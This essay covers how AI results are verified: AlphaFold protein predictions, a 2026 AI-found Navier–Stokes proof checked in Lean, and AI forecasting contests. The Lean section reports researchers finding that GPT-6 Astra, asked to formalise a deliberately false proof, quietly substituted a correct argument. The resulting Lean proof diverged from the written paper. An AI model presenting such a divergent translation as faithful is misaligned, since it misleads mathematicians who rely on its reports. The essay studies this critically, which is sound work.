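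This matters when several positions must all be right. Suppose ten residues line a pocket where a drug might bind, all with a pLDDT above 90. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were within 2 Å would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. The true chance is probably higher, because a bend in the model moves neighbouring residues in the same direction, so errors tend to occur together. It could reach 90% if the same few pockets contained all the errors.

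Some predictions were bent or had two large sections at the wrong angle to each other. The pLDDT is a poor guide to this kind of error because, as *Fold or flop* (2026) stresses, it reflects only local accuracy. A drawing of a pair of scissors with two perfect blades opened to the wrong angle would still have nearly all the local distances right. In other predictions, a short piece of the chain followed the wrong path.

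Terwilliger and colleagues also found errors in the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain and often do the protein's chemistry. About 20% of the side chains in parts with a pLDDT of at least 70 differed from the deposited model, and 7% of all those examined clearly contradicted the X-ray data. Between two crystal forms of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. Errors were just as common among the residues important enough for the original publications to discuss by name, where AlphaFold got 53 of 733 (7%) clearly wrong.

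An expert could not have found these errors by looking for unnatural shapes, because AlphaFold has learned what proteins generally look like and even its mistakes look natural. On two standard checks of molecular geometry, its models did slightly better than the deposited models, which were built from experiments. AlphaFold's models had an unusual arrangement in 0.2% of their side chains, compared with 1.5% in the deposited models.

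The sample was probably easier to predict than average. About 86% of its residues had a pLDDT above 90, and the median error over a whole chain was 1.0 Å, whereas DeepMind had found 2.3 Å in a larger set of recent structures. Only 2% of residues had a pLDDT below 70, so the table's figures for low-confidence residues are less certain.

Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment. This suits much laboratory work, because biologists often use a prediction to decide which experiment to do next. If the prediction is wrong, that experiment may well show it after some weeks or months of work. Researchers also test the predictions against measured data when they use them to solve X-ray data by molecular replacement. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) describes numerous cases in which this worked, including some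 where every known structure had failed. We can't calculate a success rate from these reports, because failed attempts are less likely to be published.

Google DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team, according to Engadget, but the stored predictions have not changed. A laboratory that measures the structure of one of these proteins in ten years can still check the prediction biologists use now.

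### CASP16 and CASP17

CASP16, held in 2024, provides more recent results than AlphaFold 2's scores. In it, 110 research groups submitted predictions for 101 targets, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025). *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* (2025) describes predicting the fold of a single protein section as a nearly solved problem and reports that no fold was missed. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) see barely any room for improvement in predictions of the main chain of single proteins, though some local details remain difficult.

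Complexes, in which several molecules fit together, are much harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (2025) reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. Complexes of antibodies with their targets are especially difficult. An antibody and a virus have not evolved together the way two parts of one protein have, so their sequences offer fewer clues about where they touch. For RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, the newer methods were usually no better than older ones, and both failed badly when no similar structure was available. CASP describes the overall results as suggesting a plateau.

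In 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners added almost two million high-confidence predictions of complexes to the AlphaFold database. Because these were selected for high confidence, the CASP16 results don't imply that half of them are wrong. But AlphaFold's record on single proteins isn't enough to justify trusting them. Users need to know how often predicted complexes with a given confidence score are correct. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) used an extra statistical step to convert AlphaFold's scores for the surfaces where proteins meet into well-calibrated probabilities that the predicted contact is good enough. They did this by adjusting the scores to match how often past predictions had been right.

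CASP17 focused on the remaining difficulties, and its conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), an early Xinhua report, is based on information from a winning team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. It came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. We can't tell from the report whether the plateau has ended, because it gives ranks without accuracy scores, and a team can rank first while still being wrong about most antibodies.

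### What a correct structure leaves out

A high GDT score means that a prediction matches one measured structure under the conditions of the experiment. Many proteins move as they work, and a crystal may hold them in only one position. Bouatta and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of AlphaFold 2 as predicting the shape a protein takes when it crystallises, which may differ from its shape in a living cell. In one of Terwilliger's cases, the prediction did not fit the map where the chain seemed to take several positions, and AlphaFold may have found one of the less common ones. CASP now has a category for proteins with more than one shape, but judging the predictions requires additional kinds of experimental data.

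AlphaFold 2 also leaves out the small molecules and metal ions that a protein may hold. These can change the protein's shape and are often the reason researchers study it. An accurate structure doesn't show what a mutation will do, either. Changing one amino acid can make a protein unstable, but it barely alters the set of related sequences that AlphaFold relies on, so the predicted shape may stay almost the same. Researchers have to test predictions about mutations separately, as OpenAI did when evaluating its own models for *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026).

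Drug developers also have to find a molecule that binds to the protein, reaches it in the body, improves the patient's health and does not cause too much harm elsewhere. CASP16 tested predictions of how drug-like molecules fit into proteins, which is part of the first step, and they often fell short of experimental accuracy. The later steps require laboratory studies and clinical trials, which take years. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind, had raised at least $7.7 billion by November 2026 without starting a clinical trial, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

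## The 2026 Navier–Stokes proof: checked by software before people understood it

Confirming a mathematical proof does not require a laboratory or a clinical trial. A theorem is true if each step of its proof follows from the ones before it, and software can check those steps once someone has written the proof in a suitable programming language. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the motion of fluids. Software had checked it within about a day of its discovery, but weeks later mathematicians were still struggling to understand it.

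### The problem and the announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. They treat the fluid as continuous instead of following its molecules, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid of constant density that cannot be compressed, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0.

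Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure (divided by the density), ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. On the right, νΔu represents friction within the fluid, which tends to even out differences in velocity. The second equation means that the volume of each piece stays constant.

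Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether it can develop a *blow-up*, or singularity, in which the speed grows without limit within a finite time. Real water cannot do this, so a blow-up would show where the equations stop describing a fluid. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a weaker sense that allows them to be rough. Mathematicians settled the two-dimensional question decades ago. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that in three dimensions the main quantity they can control is the total energy, and controlling it does not rule out ever smaller and faster whirls.

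In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them would count:

- A: with no outside force, smooth flows in infinite space always stay smooth.
- B: the same is true of flows that repeat periodically, like a wallpaper pattern in three dimensions.
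- C: in infinite space, some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown.
- D: the same can happen to a periodic flow.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims proofs of C and D. In its construction, a smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest. A vortex forms that spirals inward, stretches thin and speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite, while the total energy stays finite.

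The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the outside force the crux of the claim and asked whether the prize rules allow it. The rules allow a force in statements C and D, but it has to be smooth. Keeping it smooth is the hard part. Anyone can pick a flow that blows up and use the first equation to work out which f would produce it, but that f will normally become infinite too. According to OpenAI, the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum transfer and viscosity all become huge in its construction but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. The result doesn't show what happens to a fluid with no outside force, so statements A and C could both be true.

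OpenAI says that about 10,000 AI agents, all running on an unreleased model, worked at once to find the proof. They took about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (small units of text). Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours turning the argument into a form that software could check. At OpenAI's public prices, the computing would have cost $6–10 million, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Outsiders cannot confirm the company's figures, but they don't need them to check the theorem.

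### How a proof assistant checks a proof

OpenAI published a 166-page paper together with a version of the proof in Lean. Lean is a *proof assistant*, meaning software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Here is a complete proof in Lean:

`theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The text just before the := sign is the *formal statement*, which means that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. The text after the sign is the *proof term*. In Lean, a proof is a piece of data, and a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. The proof term takes such a pair, h, and returns its two parts in reverse order.

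A small program at the core of Lean, the *kernel*, then works out what the term proves. Since h.2 proves B and h.1 proves A, the new pair proves "B and A", which matches the statement. If the author had forgotten to swap the two parts, the pair would have proved "A and B" instead, and the kernel would have rejected it. The kernel checks long proofs the same way, but with many more comparisons.

This check gives the same result whether a mathematician wrote the proof term or an AI system produced it after a thousand faulty attempts. OpenAI could therefore use one AI model to formalise another's argument without asking anyone to trust either model.

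Lean accepts a few statements, called *axioms*, without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, including the axiom of choice. But an author can add others, even the theorem itself, and the kernel will accept them. An author can also write "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean skip a missing proof and issue a warning. A proper check therefore includes listing every axiom the final theorem depends on.

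The kernel could also contain a bug. Mathematicians addressed this possibility in November 2026, after Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. A day after its release, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations used several independent checkers, including some in other programming languages. Two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they could not accept an incorrect proof. Agreement between separately written checkers is good evidence, because they are unlikely to contain the same bug. The Go programs that had all learned from self-play were much less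 independent.

The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that OpenAI's code for the Navier–Stokes proof compiled as expected, meaning that Lean accepted it. OpenAI's public code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, includes instructions for repeating the check with a separate tool called Comparator. Finding the proof may have cost millions of dollars, but others can check it for much less.

Until recently, few mathematicians could have afforded to write such a proof in Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, cites an estimate from 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about 40 hours. He assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives

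166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours

for OpenAI's paper. Cook compares this with OpenAI's 17 hours and concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. The factor of 20 is a guess, and 17 hours is how long the work took, not how much computing it used. Even so, formalising a long proof no longer takes years.

Lean tested this particular answer in less than a day. A Go game gives a result even sooner, but it mainly tests the player rather than any single move. A laboratory can test a single AlphaFold prediction, but may need months.

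### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement. It cannot tell whether that statement means what the author intended.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example that, in essence, defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so every natural number is such a sum (7 is 7 + 0), and n does not exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set, sInf, must always return a number, and for an empty set it returns 0. The researchers then define r as 1/(n + 1) and have Lean check that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lean takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts the proof.

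This may seem harmless, since the equation holds for any number. But the same definition lets Lean prove that n is 0:

`sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n} = 0`

In ordinary English, this would mean that 0 is the smallest number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, which is false because 0 = 0 + 0. The formal statement is true under Lean's convention for empty sets, but it is not what the author meant.

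Statement C is open to the same kind of error because it denies that a certain solution exists. If the Lean definition of a smooth solution accidentally included a condition that no flow could meet, nothing would count as a solution, and the theorem would be easy to prove regardless of how the equations behave.

In January 2026, Lean users discussed an earlier disputed claim about the same problem (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). One of them posted the start of a theorem that, read literally, means no instance of the problem has a smooth solution. With sensible definitions that must be false, because a fluid at rest with no force on it stays at rest, which is a smooth solution. If Lean accepted a proof of such a theorem, something would be wrong with the definitions.

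People can run the same test on OpenAI's theorem by proving in Lean that a fluid at rest counts as a solution when there is no force. They also have to compare the definitions with Fefferman's description, including what counts as smooth, how quickly the starting velocity and the force must fade at great distances, and what it means for the energy to stay bounded. This takes expertise, but much less reading than going through the proof, because a reader can find out what a Lean theorem states without following its proof.

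The organisations that certified the Riemann proof checked its formal statement as well as its steps, but others have been less careful. Bastounis and colleagues report that in the spring of 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta said its translation of one book covered 56% of the statements it was meant to include. A Lean user, Jack McCarthy, looked through the translations and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether they were faithful mainly by asking other AI systems.

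### Where the Lean proof differs from the paper

Even if the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues claim that OpenAI's Lean proof does not, and they see this as a general risk when an AI system translates a proof into Lean. The system writes a version, Lean rejects it, and the system revises it until Lean accepts. Nothing in this process rewards keeping to the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system has to depart from it to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

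The researchers tried this with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 this expression is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took Lean's approval as support for the original argument would have been mistaken.

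Bastounis and colleagues describe in detail two mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof. One involves the paper's equation (8.19), which concerns the solution φ of Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5.

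The extra derivative comes from an infinite sum. Both proofs break F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. Every derivative of F that the proof can use shrinks the bound on a wave by a factor of roughly 1 + |k|. Solving for φ uses up one of these factors, and taking m derivatives uses up m more. If the proof starts with m + 4, three are left, so it has to add up

1 / (1 + |k|)³

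over all pairs k. In two dimensions this sum is finite for any power above 2, so three factors are enough. The Lean proof keeps four. The paper's claim is therefore stronger than the one Lean checked, although it looks correct if the paper's earlier bound on the cost of solving for φ is right.

The paper's equation (10.19) is part of a proof that two solutions to the same problem must have the same velocity. Without this proof, another flow might start in the same way, under the same force, and never blow up. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions, while the Lean proof's bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The Lean proof also replaces a known result that the paper cites for one step with a more elementary one.

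When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about these two passages, it described each mismatch in about three minutes. Checking by hand took the researchers much longer. They think there are probably more mismatches, and they expect to find others in a related OpenAI proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

If Bastounis and colleagues are right, the theorem still stands. They accept that the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They conclude that the paper still needs the same peer review as any other. For example, a mathematician who wants to use (8.19) in other work cannot cite Lean as having checked it.

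They also argue that this kind of translation may offer no confidence in a written argument. That probably goes too far in this case. Goldman's ratio here compares how likely GPT-6 Astra was to produce a working Lean proof if the paper was right with how likely it was to do so if the paper was wrong. If the model could repair any error, the ratio would be 1 and the Lean proof would be no evidence about the paper. But a serious flaw in the main construction would probably have been hard to repair in 17 hours. The Lean proof is therefore some evidence that the paper's overall plan works, but weak evidence for any particular lemma (an intermediate result).

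An AI system could translate the Lean proof back into English, but someone would have to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, even if it could tell whether any given computer program will ever stop. Mathematicians can still compare one paper with one Lean proof, as the researchers did.

### What mathematicians have learned from it

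Mathematicians mostly believe the theorem because of the Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) attributed their confidence on the day of the announcement to the Lean check, but noted that the result still faced further scrutiny. Two weeks later, Gómez-Serrano told NPR that there seemed to be a consensus that the result was correct, but the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stood. He complained that it does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard of the University of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

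Maynard was one of 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, who signed a statement on 11 September about the aims of AI companies. Bastounis and colleagues quote its description of solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving problems was a fairly good proxy until recently, because people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, which taught them something about why the theorem was true. Lean can confirm a theorem without anyone learning why it is true.

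The gap between confidence in a proof and understanding of it is even wider for the Riemann proof. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Maynard is 98 or 99% certain it is correct, although Alpöge admits he doesn't fully understand parts of it. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis and wanted a proof to explain why it is true.

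If the Lean proof's formal statement is right, readers who only need to know whether smooth flows can break down under a smooth force can rely on it. Mathematicians who hope to use the proof's ideas on another problem, such as turbulence, need a correct and clear written argument. Gómez-Serrano thinks the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

OpenAI's announcement also led to a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on related equations, partly with OpenAI's tools, and he suspects that OpenAI drew on their unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. The dispute doesn't affect the theorem, because the Lean check gives the same result whoever had the ideas. But if OpenAI's agents had a useful hint, their success would be weaker evidence that they could solve the next problem without one. The Next Web points out that formal checking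 can't settle where the ideas came from.

On 11 September 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and called the institute's process "deliberately unhurried". It promised updates but set no date for a decision. The institute's rules require a solution to have been published in a qualifying outlet for at least two years, and to be generally accepted by mathematicians, before it can win the prize. Even if a journal had published the proof in December 2026, the institute could not have awarded the prize for it before December 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money. The Next Web took this as a sign that the company doubted whether its result met the prize criteria, but OpenAI gave no such reason.

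On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this a stronger result than OpenAI's. If correct, it would also support OpenAI's conclusion by a separate route, since a force of zero is still smooth. But one key step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not released when Hindustan Times reported on the paper in late November, so outsiders could not yet fully check the proof.

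### Results without a full mechanical check

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the release, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

A reader of one of those unchecked manuscripts can either follow the argument or rely on the track record of the system that produced it. A good track record may be enough to decide what to study next, but it doesn't show which manuscripts are wrong. If another mathematician builds on a wrong one, the new work may be wrong too.

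The results with Lean proofs may also be a poor guide to whether the others are correct. If the system tried to formalise every manuscript, it would have been more likely to fail on those with errors, so errors would be more common among the unchecked manuscripts. If OpenAI left some out only because their subjects are hard to express in Lean, the difference in error rates could be small.

Expert readers do not always reach agreement, as the dispute over the *abc conjecture* shows. Take two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and let c = a + b. Then multiply together all the different prime numbers that divide a, b or c, using each prime once, and call the product R. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so R is 210, much larger than c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so R is only 6, smaller than c. Such exceptions are unusual. The conjecture is that for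 any ε > 0, however small, only finitely many cases have

c > R^(1 + ε).

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, using a theory he had developed largely on his own. Few mathematicians could follow them. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German specialists, discussed the proof with him in Kyoto in 2018 and concluded that one crucial step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. A journal run by his own institute published the papers in 2021, but many experts remained unconvinced.

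Mochizuki's disputed step either follows or it doesn't, but the experts who have studied it disagree about which, and publication after peer review did not settle the matter. A complete and faithful Lean translation of his argument could settle it, because the kernel would either accept the step or reject it, and his critics would not have to accept his account of the theory. If an AI system instead proved the abc conjecture without the disputed step, the argument over Mochizuki's proof would remain open.

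## Forecasts: confirmation by later events

Anyone can check whether an event happened without understanding how a forecaster predicted it. But most useful forecasts are probabilities, and one event shows very little about whether a probability was right. To judge a forecaster, people need the results of many forecasts, and for long-range questions they may have to wait decades.

### Scoring a probability

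Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing, and it fails. The forecast may still have been right, since events with a 70% chance don't happen three times in ten. If the bill passes, that is only weak evidence for the forecast. A pass is 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17 times as likely if the true chance was 70% as if it was 60%. Someone who thought those two chances equally likely before the vote should end up 54% confident that 70% was correct.

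The usual way to grade such forecasts is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(p − o)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions.

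The square matters because it rewards honesty. If the true chance is q, someone who says p can expect an average score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can influence only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. A rule based on the plain distance between p and o would reward exaggeration. For an event with a 70% chance, saying 100% would give a smaller average distance (0.30) than saying 70% (0.42).

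Now take two forecasters who answer many questions on which the true chance is always 70%. One always says 70% and averages 0.21. The other always says 60% and averages 0.22. The better forecaster leads by 0.01 a question on average, but gains 0.07 on the other when the event happens and loses 0.13 when it doesn't. The standard deviation of the lead on one question is therefore

0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.092,

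about nine times the lead itself. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.092 / √n. For a lead of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously, the forecasters need

n = (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340 questions.

After only 50 questions, the worse forecaster would be ahead about 22% of the time. Larger differences take fewer questions to detect. About 84 questions are enough to distinguish the better forecaster from someone who always says 50%.

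### How long it takes to get enough results

A forecaster who answers ten new questions a week needs 34 weeks to answer 340. The full test takes about eight months if each question resolves within a week, about 20 months if each takes a year, and nearly 31 years if each takes thirty years. By the end of the 20-month test, the developer may well have replaced the system. In the thirty-year case, anyone who relied on the forecasts will have made three decades of decisions before learning how good the forecasts were. Asking more questions each week would hardly shorten that test, because almost all of the delay comes after the last question.

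Accuracy on short-term forecasts doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on long-term ones. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes 2015 research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. So even the best people become less accurate as they forecast further ahead, and a machine's accuracy may fall at a different rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that researchers mostly study short-term forecasts because they don't want to wait fifty years for a result. It mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, but that study tested humans.

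Many questions may also amount to only a few if their outcomes are related. One stock market crash could settle hundreds of questions about share prices the same way. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 340 questions and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 19. Even a million such questions would be worth no more than 20.

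Forecasts about AI itself may have this problem. Astral Codex Ten reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Some experts think the misses are one large correlated failure, which could happen to a good forecaster. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened, doesn't suit this subject. Because the misses may share a cause, the long list of them is weaker evidence for choosing between these explanations than it appears.

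### AI forecasters against people

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament on a public forecasting website, with new topical questions each week and $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026). On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Hundreds of entrants forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Entrants whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest earned the most points.

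Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, while the tournament was still running. Its author, who has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, nevertheless considers such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts a season at about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part, and the winner among hundreds of entrants was probably lucky.

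Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. Expensive methods may add little, or Liang may have been lucky, though luck is a less convincing explanation because his bot was also leading a separate AI-only competition at the time.

A bot's rank can also be misleadingly high if many of its opponents hardly took part. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans in the spring 2026 Cup, which put it in the top 3%. But only 54 people had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd against them, in the lower half.

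Metaculus runs a more controlled comparison between its professional forecasters, or Pros, and the best bots. Ten Pros and ten bots answer the same questions, and the organisers combine each group's forecasts into a team forecast. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bot team's average score per question relative to the Pros, where zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the Pros did better.

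| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots have clearly improved since 2025, but the summer result can't show which team is better now. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. Metaculus would need about 600 times as many questions for a lead that small to reach two standard errors, which would take two centuries at three seasons a year. The true difference could also be several points in either direction. The spring comparison covered 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

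The team scores also depend on choosing good bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, Pros took the top four places.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark, has far more questions. Its *dataset questions* are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Its *market questions* come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above them on market questions.

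The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with systems answering different questions two years later. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that newer AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from a single point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

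Another problem, raised by Dominus (2026) in *The copier line*, is that ForecastBench gives entrants the market price along with each market question, so an entrant could simply copy it. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would appear to beat the price at the usual 5% level even if all were exactly as good as the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, so their similar scores may partly reflect the skill of the market's traders.

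Some AI developers say they have beaten markets with real money. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If every price had been fair, his chance of doing this would have been at most about 1 in 55,000, whatever his betting strategy. That would be strong evidence of skill if he had been chosen in advance. But his return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and the more people trade, the more likely it is that one of them will be extremely lucky.

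For questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now seem roughly as good as skilled human forecasters. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge on questions that take years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. Forecasting contests also don't show whether an AI can predict the effects of a policy.

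### Testing on the past

Developers can avoid the wait by *backtesting*, which means asking a system to "forecast" events that have already happened. Hindustan Times describes start-ups that give their AI a snapshot of old data, change its instructions and run it again on the same questions as often as they like. Developers can't retest human forecasters this way, because people remember what happened.

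A language model tested on a past event may already have the answer from its training data. Even if those data stop before the event, its search tool may return a later article, or a page with an old publication date that someone has since updated. Telling the model to ignore this information is no safeguard, because nobody can easily check whether it has done so.

A small leak can reverse a comparison. Suppose the forecaster who always says 60% has seen the answers to 5% of the questions and gets a perfect score on those. The average falls to

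0.95 × 0.22 = 0.209,

which beats the better forecaster's honest 0.21. The apparent advantage would disappear as soon as the system had to forecast real future events.

Repeated runs can mislead even without a leak. If a developer tries 100 versions on the same old questions and keeps the best one, its score will be partly luck. To find out how good it is, the developer needs questions that weren't used to choose it.

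*AI forecasting in 2026* gives leakage as a reason to distrust claims, based on backtests, that AI forecasts as well as humans. As Epoch AI points out, ForecastBench avoids leaks from training by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. CASP protects its protein tests similarly, by collecting predictions before laboratories publish the structures. But a CASP structure often exists already and takes only months to publish, whereas a thirty-year forecast has no answer yet.

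Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal experiment on long-range forecasting would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it to forecast them. One could try this by training a model only on text written before 1990. But that model would have much less training data than current systems, so its accuracy might be a poor guide to theirs.

### Finding contradictions before the event

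Some errors can be detected immediately. Suppose a system gives an event a 70% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not happening. The two figures should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong. Changing them to 60% and 40% would improve the average Brier score by 0.01 whether or not the event happened. Establishing a difference of that size between the two forecasters above took 340 resolved questions, but this one can be found with two questions that have not yet resolved.

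Fluri and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. They look for a set of questions whose true answers must stand in a known relation to one another, even though nobody knows the answers. If a system's answers break that relation, it has made a mistake somewhere. For forecasting, they tested four rules:

- **Negation:** the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%.
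- **Paraphrasing:** rewording a question must not change the answer.
- **Monotonicity:** some quantities can move in only one direction. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall between 2028 and 2032.
- **Bayes' rule:** for any two events A and B, P(A | B) × P(B) must equal P(B | A) × P(A), since both are the chance that A and B happen together.

They asked two OpenAI models of the time 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, and measured each violation on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often violations exceeded 0.2. For negation, the example of 70% and 50% is a violation of 0.2.

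| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
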